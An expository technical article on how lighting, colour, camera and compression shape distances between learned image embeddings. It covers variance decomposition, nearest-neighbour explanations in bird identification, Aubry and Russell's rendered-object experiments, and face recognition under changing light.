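# How lighting, colour and other nuisance variables dominate learned image similarity and distort nearest-neighbour explanations

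## Image embeddings, nearest neighbours and nuisance variables

An image embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a trained neural network computes from an image. Images with similar content tend to get similar vectors, so the distance between two vectors gives an estimate of how alike the images are. Image search uses these distances, as do many systems for identifying faces and removing near-duplicates from large collections. Nearest-neighbour explanations also use them, showing the user a model's answer for a new photograph alongside the known photographs whose vectors are closest to its own.

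Two photographs may have close embeddings because both show a Caspian tern, or because both were taken at dusk with the same phone. The distance between the embeddings is a single number, so it isn't enough to identify the cause.

### How an encoder turns an image into a vector

The network that computes the embedding is called the encoder. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, contains 150,528 numbers, and comparing those numbers directly works badly. Brust and Denzler (2018), in *Not just a matter of semantics*, note that shifting an image by a single pixel is enough to put it at a considerable distance from the original. An encoder reduces the pixels to a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, and its training determines which information those numbers keep.

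Older encoders are mostly convolutional networks, which pass small learned filters over the image in successive layers. ResNet-50, a widely used example, ends in a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers in each cell, and averaging over the cells gives an embedding of 2,048 numbers. Newer encoders are mostly vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a vector. It adds an extra vector, the class token, which gathers information from all the patches as it passes through the layers. Its final state is usually the embedding, which has 384 numbers in a small vision transformer and 4,096 in the largest recent ones, and nobody assigns a meaning to any individual number.

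Most users keep the encoder frozen, meaning they never adjust the trained network's weights. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) point out in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* that freezing preserves both what the network has learned and any irregularities in its embeddings.

Two measures of closeness are common. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers. Cosine similarity compares the vectors' directions. It multiplies their corresponding numbers, adds up the products and divides by both vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

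The measures can disagree. Take three embeddings of only two numbers each, a = (3, 4), b = (6, 8) and c = (4, 3):

- Euclidean distance from a to b: √(3² + 4²) = 5
- Euclidean distance from a to c: √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41
- Cosine similarity of a and b: (3·6 + 4·8) / (5·10) = 1
- Cosine similarity of a and c: (3·4 + 4·3) / (5·5) = 0.96

The nearest neighbour of a is c by Euclidean distance but b by cosine similarity, because b points in exactly the same direction as a and differs only in length. Dividing every vector by its own length first removes the disagreement. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 × (1 − cosine similarity), so both measures put the neighbours in the same order.

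### What encoders learn from

Which images an encoder represents as similar depends on the task it was trained on. Ramos and colleagues sort the 47 encoders in their study into three families by training task.

Supervised encoders learn from labelled images. The standard collection is ImageNet, whose usual version has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The encoder feeds a simple classifier, and training adjusts both to make the predicted category match the label. This objective rewards only telling the listed categories apart. After training, the engineer can discard the classifier and keep the encoder.

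Self-supervised encoders learn from images alone. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, a method that trains two copies of one network, a student and a teacher. DINO makes several views of each image by taking two large crops and a number of small ones, and randomly changing their colour and sharpness. The student processes all the views and the teacher only the large crops. Training pushes the student's output for one view towards the teacher's output for another view of the same image, while the teacher's weights follow a slowly updated moving average of the student's. The outputs would also match perfectly if the network gave the same output for every image, so DINO recentres and sharpens the teacher's outputs to prevent this.

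*DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) scaled the recipe up to 142 million images and added a second task, in which the student must match the teacher on patches hidden from the student. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) scaled it further, to a network of 6.7 billion parameters and a main training set of 1,689 million images drawn from some 17 billion Instagram pictures. It also added a step that stops the patch-level vectors from degrading during long training.

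Image-text encoders learn from pictures with captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which was trained on 400 million such pairs from the internet. Its image encoder and text encoder produce vectors of the same size. Each training step takes a batch of N images with their N captions, and the objective raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. CLIP's batch size of 32,768 gives over a billion pairings per step. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduced SigLIP, which uses the same pairings but classifies each one separately as a match or not, whereas CLIP scores each pairing against all the others in the batch.

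Some later models combine these approaches. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes SigLIP 2 as combining caption matching with self-distillation and masked prediction, which are both self-supervised tasks. *TIPSv2* (2026) accordingly puts SigLIP 2 in a group of combined approaches, separate from CLIP's group and DINOv3's.

### Nearest-neighbour search and the pictures it puts before users

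A k-nearest-neighbour search finds the k images in a collection whose embeddings are closest to that of a query image. The system embeds every image in the collection once and stores the resulting vectors. It then embeds each query with the same encoder, measures its distance to the stored vectors and returns the k closest images. For collections of many millions of images, software such as the Faiss library speeds up the search by indexing the vectors.

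If the neighbours have labels, the search can classify an image by a vote among them. Caron and colleagues tested frozen embeddings this way and found that 20 neighbours worked best in most of their runs. With a small vision transformer trained with DINO, the vote gave the correct ImageNet category for 78.3% of test images. Distances between embeddings can therefore largely reflect image content, even when the encoder was trained without labels.

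An encoder's embedding distances can also help determine which images later encoders are trained on. Oquab and colleagues assembled much of the DINOv2 training set by searching a pool of web images for the neighbours of pictures in trusted collections, typically four neighbours for each. Siméoni and colleagues then used DINOv2 embeddings to group the images from which they picked the DINOv3 training set.

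Bird identification is a familiar use of nearest neighbours as explanations. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built a nearest-neighbour classifier on a standard collection of 5,994 training photographs of 200 species. It compares ResNet-50 embeddings by cosine distance and takes a vote among the 20 nearest neighbours. If 14 of the 20 neighbours of a new photograph are Caspian terns, the system answers "Caspian tern" with 70% confidence and shows the user the five closest of those 14 pictures. The user then decides whether to accept the label. These pictures helped produce the answer, unlike examples looked up after a separate classifier has decided. The method is almost as accurate as an ordinary classifier on the same encoder, with 85.46% of test birds right against 85.83%.

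The display may be too persuasive. All the pictures come from the predicted species, and species of tern look much alike, so five photographs can make a wrong label look right. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect with 60 lay users, who judged bird labels, half of them classifier mistakes. Users who saw neighbours only from the predicted species rejected just 22.28% of the wrong labels. Others saw one neighbour from each of the five most probable species and rejected 49.31%. This second group also accepted fewer correct labels (79.78% against 90.99%), but its overall accuracy was higher, at 64.58% against 54.55%. Both displays used the same kind of embedding and search, and differed only in which neighbours they showed.

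Sometimes an image's nearest neighbours share its background but not its subject. In the 2022 study by Nguyen and colleagues, the nearest-neighbour classifier labelled a photograph of an ibex, a wild goat, as a parachute. The ibex stood against a blue sky with clouds, and many of the closest ImageNet photographs showed parachutes in front of a similar sky.

### Nuisance variables

A nuisance variable is a property that varies between images but is irrelevant to the question. The sky is one when the question is what animal is in that photograph. The same property can be a nuisance for one question and relevant to another. In a picture of a town hall after dark, darkness is a nuisance when the task is to identify the building, but it is the relevant property when the task is to tell whether it is night, and the building's identity is then the nuisance.

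A property of a picture, or of how it was taken, is a nuisance variable for a given question if changing that property alone would not change the correct answer. Whether a property is a nuisance therefore depends on the question. For an investigator trying to identify which camera took a photograph of a town hall, the town hall is a nuisance variable, and the useful information is in the faint traces left by the camera.

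A nuisance variable can make an image harder to identify. An underexposed photograph can be so dark that nobody can name the building, although the correct answer has not changed. A nuisance variable can also carry information about the answer. If every picture of the stadium in a collection comes from an evening match, darkness will help a search find the stadium until somebody photographs it in the morning. Ramos and colleagues observed that traces of camera and processing improved or damaged predictions of content, depending on how they lined up with the content labels in the collection.

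The nuisance variables that matter most here are low-level properties of the light and the recording more than of the objects. Some belong to the scene. The direction of the light determines where shadows fall and which surfaces shine, and its intensity determines how much light there is to record. Others come from the camera and its settings. Exposure is the amount of light the sensor captures, and it can cancel or exaggerate differences in scene intensity. For example, a long exposure in a dim room may give the same pixel brightness as a short one in the sun. A colour cast is a tint over the whole image, such as the uncorrected orange of indoor bulbs. Contrast is the spread between dark and light, and haze, lens and editing software all affect it. The camera model also affects the image through its sensor and built-in processing. Compression, chiefly JPEG, discards fine detail to make files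 smaller.

Ramos and colleagues studied twelve camera and file factors, including camera model (88 models), exposure (16 levels) and JPEG compression (6 levels). Many of the variations are too subtle for people to notice. They found that similarity between embeddings depended on these factors as well as on what the images showed. This is a weaker claim than dominance, which would require a nuisance variable to account for more of the distance between embeddings than semantic content does on a stated set of images.

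### Visual similarity and similarity of meaning

Brust and Denzler measured how closely visual similarity matches similarity of meaning in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They used five measures of similarity in meaning, all based on WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy (an orchid is a flower, a flower is a plant). They also used five measures of visual similarity. Three compare images pixel by pixel or region by region, one compares hand-designed summaries of the whole scene, and one counts how often trained ResNet-32 networks mistake one class for another. They computed every measure for every pair of classes, averaging the image comparisons over all test images of the two classes, and then checked whether the measures ranked the pairs in the same order.

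The five measures of meaning agreed well with one another, partly because all five rest on the same hierarchy. Their average rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The visual measures hardly agreed with one another, at 0.17, so "looks similar" can mean several different things. The combined visual measure and the combined measure of meaning were related, but only weakly, with a correlation of 0.23. A crude rule that calls two images similar only if they belong to the same class reached 0.17 against the same visual measure.

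None of the five visual measures is a distance between embeddings, so the 0.23 figure should not be taken as a result about modern embeddings. The measure closest to an embedding distance, the confusions of the trained networks, correlated with meaning at 0.39, which is consistent with the idea that training brings a network's measure of similarity closer to meaning. Averaging also hides differences between photographs. One dark photograph of an orchid has little effect on the average for all orchids, but a nearest-neighbour search returns individual photographs, so the darkness can affect the results.

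Looks and meaning disagreed for some pairs of classes. An orchid and a sunflower are close in meaning but look quite different. Among pairs that look alike but differ in meaning, the worst disagreements all paired "forest" with an animal, because photographs of those animals usually have something like a forest in the background. Brust and Denzler suspect that the disagreement comes partly from the labels. "Deer" and "forest" are distant concepts, but a full description of a deer photograph would mention the trees, which would bring it closer in meaning to a forest photograph. Whether the trees are a nuisance variable depends on what someone wants to know about the picture.

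## What it means for a nuisance variable to dominate similarity

Lighting, colour and other nuisance variables can be clearly detectable in an embedding yet have little effect on which images are close together. Three claims about them are easy to confuse. A factor (any property that varies between images) is *encoded* if a simple predictor can recover it from the embedding. It is *dominant* on a given set of images if it accounts for more of the distance between embeddings than semantic content does. It is *used* if changing it changes the model's output.

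### Encoded, but neither dominant nor used

Suppose an encoder gives each image an embedding of two numbers. The first is 0 for images of class A and 0.6 for images of class B. The second is 0 for images from one camera and 0.1 for images from another. A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the frozen embeddings, can identify the camera every time by checking whether the second number exceeds 0.05. The camera is therefore encoded, but it is far from dominant. Changing the class moves the embedding by a squared distance of 0.36, while changing the camera moves it by 0.01. If the model's final classifier checks only whether the first number exceeds 0.3, it doesn't use the camera either, because changing the camera never changes its prediction.

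*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) draws a similar distinction formally. It defines a property as encoded in a representation if the two share more than a threshold amount of mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The property is decodable if some predictor from a stated family recovers it to within a stated error. "Encoded" as defined above corresponds to the paper's "decodable", usually with linear classifiers as the family. A non-linear predictor may recover properties that a linear one can't. The paper also states as a proposition that decodability does not imply use. A predictor may recover a property perfectly even if changing that property leaves the classifier's outputs unchanged, as with the camera.

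*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews cases in artificial networks and brains where information is encoded but not necessarily used. Language models can encode linguistic properties that their training task did not require, and a probe's accuracy doesn't reliably track how much a property matters to the model's behaviour. In human vision, researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object. To test whether information is used, Hu and colleagues recommend removing or changing it and checking whether the later computation changes as expected.

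*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) points out in its analysis of the language model BERT that a model can use a property only if the property is extractable from its representations. A failed linear probe doesn't rule out that the model uses the property, though, since its later layers may be non-linear and recover what the probe missed.

Whether a nuisance variable is used also depends on what comes after the encoder. A classifier that doesn't use the second number in the embedding isn't affected by the camera. A nearest-neighbour classifier on the same embeddings adds up the differences in all the numbers, so the camera enters every distance it computes. Whether this changes the classifier's answer depends on the size of the camera's contribution, which dominance is meant to measure.

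### Dividing the variance between factors

*Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery* (Aubry and Russell, 2015) measures a factor's contribution by its share of the variance of the embeddings. This variance is the average squared distance of the embeddings from their mean. The method needs a set of images in which the factors vary independently, for example one that shows every object under every light. Such sets are hard to photograph, but a computer can render them.

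The calculation starts by subtracting the mean embedding from every embedding, so that what remains averages to zero. Then, for each value of each factor, it averages the embeddings of all the images with that value. The average over all bright images, for instance, includes every object equally often, so it reflects what bright images have in common. Aubry and Russell call this average a marginal feature. Each image's centred embedding is the sum of the marginal features for its own factor values, plus a residual:

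F(θ) = F₁(θ₁) + F₂(θ₂) + … + F_N(θ_N) + Δ(θ)

Here θ lists the image's factor values (such as its object and lighting), F_k is the marginal feature for factor k, and Δ is the residual, which contains the effects of particular combinations of factor values. If extra light moves the embeddings of cars in one direction and those of chairs in another, no single marginal feature for brightness can describe both movements, so the residual includes the discrepancy.

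The benefit of using averages is that the variances add up as well:

var(F) = var(F₁) + var(F₂) + … + var(F_N) + var(Δ)

Squaring a sum produces cross terms, such as the product of the brightness feature and the object feature. When the two factors vary independently, this product averages to zero, because its average equals the product of the two features' averages, which are both zero. The residual's cross terms also average to zero, because the residual averages to zero over the images that share any one factor value. Dividing each variance by var(F) therefore gives variance shares that sum to 100%.

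With ordinary photographs, category is often the only labelled factor. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) uses a one-factor version of the calculation on 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 object categories. For each dimension extracted from a vision model, it computes the share of variance that lies between categories. If the 12 photographs in a category all score alike on a dimension, the dimension probably reflects meaning, and if they score very differently, it may reflect texture or colour. The variance within categories combines the effects of lighting, background, pose and differences between objects, so it can't show which of them matters. The method can still rule out dominance when applied to a whole embedding, because if category accounts for more than half of the variance, no nuisance variable that varies independently of category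 can account for more.

A high combined share of variance for several factors is weak evidence about the share of any one of them. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, give a toy case in which the embedding contains no information about one of two factors. Together the two factors still appear to explain 99.1% of the variance, because the other factor supplies nearly all of it. The figure falls to 56.4% after whitening, which rescales the embeddings so that every direction has the same variance. Uselis and colleagues also whitened the embeddings of CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models and found that the factors jointly explained roughly 40% to 60% of the variance, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Whitening suits their question, which is whether an embedding is a sum of separate parts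 for separate factors. It would be wrong for a test of dominance, because it removes the differences in variance that such a test measures.

### From variance to distance

Variance shares matter for similarity because they are also shares of the average squared distance. Draw two images independently at random from the set. Call their embeddings x and y, the mean embedding m and the total variance V. Then

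‖x − y‖² = ‖x − m‖² + ‖y − m‖² − 2 (x − m)·(y − m)

The first two terms each average V. The last term averages zero, because the draws are independent and both x − m and y − m average to zero. The expected squared distance is therefore 2V.

The same argument applies to each part of the decomposition. For example, the expected squared distance between the brightness features of two random images is twice the variance of those features. Since every part doubles, a factor with 69% of the variance contributes 69% of the average squared distance. A nuisance variable therefore dominates similarity on a given set of images if it accounts for more of the variance than the semantic content does.

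For cosine similarity, the calculation must use embeddings scaled to length 1, for which V equals 1 minus the average cosine similarity of a random pair. Shares can differ before and after scaling, because scaling removes any effect a factor has on an embedding's length.

The result concerns the average over all pairs, most of which are far apart, but a nearest-neighbour search depends on the few closest images. A large share therefore makes errors more likely but does not guarantee them.

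### A bright picture of the right thing and a dark picture of the wrong one

Take the two-number embedding again, but let the second number record brightness in place of the camera, with dark at 0 and bright at 0.9. The classes stay at 0 and 0.6. The set contains one image of each combination, and the dark image of class A is the query. Its squared distances to the other three are:

- Bright A: 0.9² = 0.81
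- Dark B: 0.6² = 0.36
- Bright B: 0.6² + 0.9² = 1.17

The nearest neighbour is the dark B, which belongs to the wrong class. A linear probe would still predict the class perfectly from the first number.

A factor with two equally common values a distance d apart has a variance of d²/4. Class (d = 0.6) therefore has a variance of 0.09 and brightness (d = 0.9) has 0.2025, so brightness accounts for 69% of the total variance of 0.2925 and class for 31%. Two random draws differ in class half the time and in brightness half the time, so their average squared distance is 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.585, which is twice the total variance.

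The probe succeeds where the search fails because it can ignore the brightness direction, while the distance used in the search includes every direction. In *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, Lindsey and Issa (2024) call this kind of representation factorised, meaning that different factors vary along perpendicular directions. A network could also discard brightness, or entangle it with class so that the two vary along the same directions. Factorising makes class easier to identify with a linear classifier, but it doesn't reduce the contribution of brightness to distance.

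Probe accuracy doesn't measure how much a variable dominates similarity, because accuracy can change while the variable's share of the variance stays the same. Lindsey and Issa showed this with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. They rotated the average responses to the different objects so that the differences between objects overlapped more with the variation among images of the same object. This left the proportions of variance between and within objects unchanged, but a decoder became significantly worse at identifying the objects.

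Modern encoders are at least partly factorised. Uselis and colleagues found that the directions for different factors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.09 to 0.12 in pretrained encoders, compared with 0.32 in a randomly initialised one. Treating two factors as perpendicular axes is therefore a plausible simplification.

Adding another dark image of class A, taken from a slightly different viewpoint and at a squared distance of 0.09 from the query, corrects the error because this image becomes the nearest neighbour. The encoder is the same, and the brightness axis still carries about 66% of the variance across the five images. The original search failed only because the collection had no image that resembled the query in both class and brightness.

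The share also depends on the collection. If the classes remain equally common but nine in ten images of each class are dark, the variance of brightness falls to 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.0729, which is less than the 0.09 for class. Its share drops from 69% to 45%, and class becomes the dominant factor without any change to the encoder. The rare bright images can still be matched to the wrong class, since a bright A is still closer to a bright B than to any dark A. Because dominance depends on both the encoder and the collection, researchers can test for its effects by changing what the collection contains.

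### Aubry and Russell's rendered objects

Aubry and Russell applied the decomposition to the convolutional networks AlexNet, VGG and Places. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and VGG, which came from Oxford, were both trained to classify objects. Places has the same architecture as AlexNet but was trained on photographs of scenes. All three are long out of date, so the numbers don't describe current encoders.

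The images showed 3D models of 1,261 chairs, 701 sofas, 485 cars, 258 beds and 191 toilets. Each experiment used one category and varied both the object's style, meaning which 3D model the image showed, and one other property, such as surface colour (125 values), light position (36) or rotation angle (36). Style is the semantic content in these comparisons, which is a demanding choice because it requires telling one chair from another, not just a chair from a car.

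Aubry and Russell recorded three successive layers, pool5, fc6 and fc7. The last of these comes just before the classifier's output. In fc7, averaged over the five categories, the variance divided as follows:

| Colour varied | Network | Colour | Style | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | AlexNet | 24.0% | 52.5% | 23.5% |
| Object | VGG | 25.0% | 51.3% | 23.6% |
| Object | Places | 34.9% | 40.3% | 24.8% |
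| Background | AlexNet | 14.4% | 61.8% | 23.9% |
| Background | VGG | 14.3% | 65.3% | 20.4% |
| Background | Places | 35.1% | 40.9% | 24.0% |

Colour had a large share but did not dominate in any of the three networks. It came closest in the Places network, and Aubry and Russell suggest that colour indicates scene type better than object category.

Colour did dominate for cars, a clear exception that the averages hide. Aubry and Russell's *Supplementary material for ICCV submission 667* gives the results by category. For cars, colour accounted for 63.7% of the variance in fc7 in Places, 51.0% in AlexNet and 45.3% in VGG, while style accounted for 16.5%, 26.5% and 30.3%. For chairs, colour accounted for only 13.2% in the same AlexNet layer and style for 62.3%. Aubry and Russell attribute the high style share of chairs to their greater diversity. The encoder and the range of colours were the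 same for both categories, so the difference came from the objects.

The shares for cars translate into distances. For AlexNet, two renderings of the same car in randomly chosen colours differ by the colour part and the residual, which add up to 73.5% of the average squared distance between any two renderings. Two randomly chosen cars in the same colour differ by the style part and the residual, which add up to 49.0%. On average, then, a different car in the same colour was closer than the same car in another colour.

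The choice of layer matters too. Averaged over rotation, position and scale, viewpoint accounted for 26.4% of the variance in AlexNet's pool5 features and 15.6% in fc7, while style rose from 28.2% to 49.4%. Aubry and Russell also used nearest-neighbour search to match 1,000 photographs to rendered views of the chairs. The matched chair faced within 20 degrees of the correct direction for 60% of the photographs with pool5 features, 39% with fc6 and 26% with fc7. Neighbours matched the viewpoint less often in layers where viewpoint had a smaller share of the variance. This is only a parallel trend, but we would expect it if variance shares affect search results.

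The paper also tested real photographs of 80 objects, each shown from 41 viewpoints. Rotation and style were much closer there, at 29.5% and 30.5% in AlexNet's fc7. The collection has only ten objects per category, which limits how much style can vary.

### The missing figure for lighting

The tables in the main text of the 2015 paper don't include lighting's share of the variance. Two sets of figures for it are on another page of the supplement, also titled *Supplementary material for ICCV submission 667*. In one set, lighting accounted for 0.9% to 1.7% of the variance, compared with 72.5% to 77.4% for style. In the other, it accounted for 0.1% to 0.2%, compared with 91.8% to 93.8% for style. Aubry and Russell conclude that the networks were "largely independent from lighting".

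That conclusion is too strong for the first set, because the residual there was between 21.4% and 26.0%. Pictures of the same object differ only in lighting, so all the variance among them is due to lighting. In AlexNet's fc7, this variance is the 1.7% share for lighting plus the 23.2% residual, or 24.9% in total. Moving the light therefore had a noticeable effect, but its direction depended on the object. Aubry and Russell note that light was not well separated from style. Lighting still fell well short of dominance, since style accounted for 75.1% of the variance.

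The experiment was also limited to matte objects, with a light that moved from left to right and from front to back around them. The results don't cover underexposed photographs, coloured light or reflections on shiny surfaces.

Later work on other networks also found weak effects of lighting. Lindsey and Issa compared many trained networks with an untrained ResNet-50 on 100 base scenes, making ten versions of each scene for every factor they varied. Training typically made the final layers less sensitive to lighting and background, relative to the other factors, but more sensitive to an object's pose and the camera's viewpoint. *Three-stage processing of category and variation information*, a study of brain recordings that also analysed a network model, found that changes of pose drastically entangled the model's object representations while lighting had little impact. Lighting could still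 dominate similarity in image sets where the objects are more alike or the light changes more.

### Hard cases for the definition

When the task is to identify a bird's species, plumage colour is semantic content, because changing it from red to yellow may change the correct answer. A colour cast over the whole photograph is a nuisance variable for the same task. Both change the colour of the bird's pixels, and an encoder may shift the embedding in a similar direction for both. A measurement of how much "colour" affects similarity would then mix content with nuisance. To separate them, the test images have to vary the plumage colour and the colour of the light independently.

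In microscope images of tumour tissue, pathologists use a brown stain called DAB to mark cells that contain Ki67, a protein found in dividing cells, so the brown colour is what they are looking for. *K-CLUE* (2026) examined which measured properties were associated with the ten directions of largest variance in several frozen encoders. All of the encoders captured the stain, but not always in the leading direction. In HoVer-NeXt, the stain's correlation was 0.838 with the second direction and only 0.238 with the first, which mainly followed nucleus size. In UNI2 and Virchow2, the slide that a cell came from was associated with all ten directions. *K-CLUE* takes this as a sign that image acquisition conditions dominate the variance. However, an association with all ten directions does not show how much of the variance the slide explains, and slides can also differ in the tissue they contain.

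Redness in a skin lesion is harder to classify as nuisance or content. Redness from a camera's colour settings is plainly a nuisance, while redness of the skin itself is content if the question is whether the skin is inflamed. If the question is whether a growth is malignant, the skin's redness is a nuisance variable by the definition, because rubbing the growth would make it redder without changing the diagnosis. Like darkness in the stadium pictures, redness may still be useful evidence if malignant growths in the collection tend to be redder. But two lesions can match in redness and have different diagnoses, which matters to a doctor who is shown one as a reason for the other's diagnosis.

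Lighting that correlates with place causes a different problem, because the decomposition assumes that factors vary independently. In the example with two axes, suppose the classes are a stadium and a town hall, with equally many photographs of each. Nine in ten stadium photographs are dark, and nine in ten town hall photographs are bright. Averaging by place attributes 75% of the variance to place, and averaging by brightness attributes 89% to brightness. The shares sum to 164% because each average picks up part of the other factor. For example, the average stadium photograph is much darker than the average town hall photograph, so averaging by place counts that difference in brightness as an effect of place.

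Comparing pictures of the same place isolates the variation that only brightness can explain, which is 25% of the total. Comparing pictures of equal brightness isolates the 11% that only place can explain. The remaining 64% could be assigned to either factor, so brightness accounts for 25% to 89% of the variance and place for 11% to 75%, and this collection can't show which one dominates. A balanced set, with equally many dark and bright pictures of each building, gives a definite split of 69% for brightness and 31% for place. These percentages describe how the encoder responds to the two factors on the balanced set. A search of the original collection will still return neighbours that depend on its mix of dark stadiums and bright town halls.

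## Why changes of lighting can outweigh changes of object

Moving a lamp changes the brightness of almost every pixel in a photograph. Swapping the object for another of the same kind, such as one face for another, may change the pixels much less. This imbalance comes from how surfaces reflect light, so it exists before an encoder processes the image. Much of the evidence comes from face recognition, because faces share a layout and differ mainly in small details of shape and colouring.

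### The Lambertian model

The Lambertian model describes an ideal matte surface, which scatters light equally in all directions and so looks equally bright from every viewpoint. Chalk comes close. The brightness of a point p in the image is

E(p) = a(p) × L × cos θ(p)

Here a(p) is the reflectance at that point, the fraction of incoming light that the surface reflects. L is the strength of the light, and θ(p) is the angle between the light's direction and the surface normal, a line at right angles to the surface. A patch is brightest when it faces the lamp directly. As it tilts away, the same light spreads over a larger area, so the patch darkens.

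Imagine a face reduced to two pixels, one for each cheek. The cheeks face 45 degrees to the left and right of the camera and reflect all the light that reaches them, and the lamp has a strength of 1. The brightness of the left and right cheeks is then:

- Lamp 30 degrees to the left: cos 15° ≈ 0.97 and cos 75° ≈ 0.26
- Lamp 30 degrees to the right: 0.26 and 0.97
- Lamp 30 degrees to the left, second person whose skin reflects 10% less light: 0.87 and 0.23

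Moving the lamp changes each pixel by 0.71, which gives a squared distance of 1.0. Changing the person but not the lamp gives a squared distance of only 0.01, so an image of a different person in the same light is far closer to the original than an image of the same person in different light.

The model also shows that the effect of lighting has a simple structure. Describe the lamp by a vector s of three numbers, which points towards the lamp and has a length equal to its strength. If n(p) is the surface normal as a vector of length 1, then L × cos θ(p) equals n(p)·s, and the brightness is

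E(p) = a(p)n₁(p) × s₁ + a(p)n₂(p) × s₂ + a(p)n₃(p) × s₃

In each term, the first factor depends only on the surface and the second only on the lamp. Calculating a(p)n₁(p) for every pixel gives one fixed image, and the other two terms give two more. Every photograph of the surface is a weighted sum of these three images, and moving the lamp changes only the weights. All the photographs therefore lie in a three-dimensional linear subspace, even if each has a million pixels. This holds only for a fixed viewpoint, a matte surface, a distant light and no shadows. Where the surface faces away from the lamp, the formula gives a negative brightness, but the surface is actually black.

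Images that vary along only three dimensions can still be very far apart. When the lamp vector changes from s to s′, each pixel changes by a(p) n(p)·(s′ − s). This is zero only where the surface is black or its normal is perpendicular to the change in the lamp vector, so most pixels change. The change also depends on the object's reflectance and shape, so the same movement of the lamp can shift the images of two objects in different directions. This resembles the interaction between light and object that Aubry and Russell found in network features.

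*Eigenfaces vs. Fisherfaces* (Belhumeur, Hespanha and Kriegman, 1997) describes a recognition method based on these subspaces. It builds a subspace for each person from three or more photographs taken under different lights, then assigns a new photograph to the person whose subspace is closest. If faces followed the model exactly, this method would make no errors under any lighting. The pixels therefore still contain the information about identity after the lighting changes, even though the ordinary distance between two photographs can be misleading. Real faces follow the model only roughly, because noses cast shadows, skin shines and expressions change.

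### Comparing faces under different light

Moses, Adini and Ullman (1994), in *Face Recognition*, concluded that changes of lighting and viewing direction almost always alter the image of a face more than a change of identity does. A later journal article with the same title, by Adini, Moses and Ullman (1997), gives detailed measurements from photographs of 25 men without glasses, beards or moustaches, each with his head in a fixed position and a light on his left or right. A face counted as missed if two pictures of it under different lights were further apart than a picture of it and one of another man under the same light.

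When the lighting changed, comparing raw pixel values missed all 25 faces. Each man's picture was closer to every other man's picture in the same light than to his own in the other light. Turning the camera by 34 degrees also made the comparison miss every face. When the comparison included the whole face, a smile caused no misses, probably because it changes relatively few pixels. A more drastic expression, with closed eyes and an open mouth, made the comparison miss 60% of the faces.

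Adini and colleagues then tested 107 ways of processing the images, including edge maps and filters that respond to stripes of a particular width and direction. Engineers had often considered such representations relatively insensitive to lighting. Most of them still missed more than half the faces when the light changed sides. Filters that responded to horizontal features did best, missing 20%. The edges of the eyes, mouth and eyebrows are largely horizontal and come from changes in reflectance, so they stay fairly stable when the light moves sideways. When the light moved only from the left to the centre, the best representations missed 8%.

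This test is difficult for the methods because every wrong face has the same lighting as the query. But people who learned to recognise faces from the same collection correctly identified more than 97% of new pictures, so the images contained enough information to identify the faces. When the faces were upside down, accuracy under new lighting fell to 89%. Adini and colleagues suggest that people compensate for lighting partly by using knowledge of how faces usually look, which simple filters lack.

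### Principal components and Fisher's discriminant

Early face recognition systems often compressed images with principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which the images vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on, and keeps only the first few. These directions can be displayed as face-like images called eigenfaces. The system recognises a new face by finding its nearest neighbour among the compressed images.

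Principal component analysis doesn't use labels, so it keeps whichever factor accounts for the most variance. In the balanced two-number example above, where brightness dominated, keeping one component would preserve brightness and discard class. The dark images of classes A and B would then have identical representations.

Fisher's linear discriminant, developed in 1936, does use labels. It chooses directions that maximise the variation between classes relative to the variation within them. In the same example it would choose the class direction, along which images of the same class don't vary. Belhumeur and colleagues called their version for faces Fisherfaces. The basic calculation fails because a photograph has far more pixels than the collection has images, so they first reduced the number of dimensions with principal component analysis before applying the discriminant.

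They tested the methods on 330 photographs of five people from a Harvard collection, in which only the direction of the main light varied. Every method learned from 30 images with the light within 15 degrees of the camera's axis. The test images had the light up to 15, 30 or 45 degrees away. A second test used 160 photographs of 16 people from Yale, with changes of light, expression and glasses. For each test image there, the methods learned from all the others. All the methods were nearest-neighbour classifiers except the subspace method, which looked for the nearest subspace. Their error rates were:

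| Method | Harvard, up to 15° | Harvard, 30° | Harvard, 45° | Yale, close crop | Yale, full face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenfaces | 0.0% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 24.4% | 19.4% |
| Eigenfaces without the first three components | 0.0% | 4.4% | 27.7% | 15.3% | 10.8% |
| Normalised pixels | 0.0% | 0.0% | 33.9% | 23.9% | 20.0% |
| Subspace for each person | 0.0% | 4.4% | 9.2% | 21.6% | 15.6% |
| Fisherfaces | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.6% | 7.3% | 0.6% |

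The eigenface results are for 10 components on the Harvard images and 30 on the Yale images. The normalised pixels have the same average and variance in every image. This cancels the effects of the light's strength and the camera's automatic brightness adjustment, but not the effect of the light's direction.

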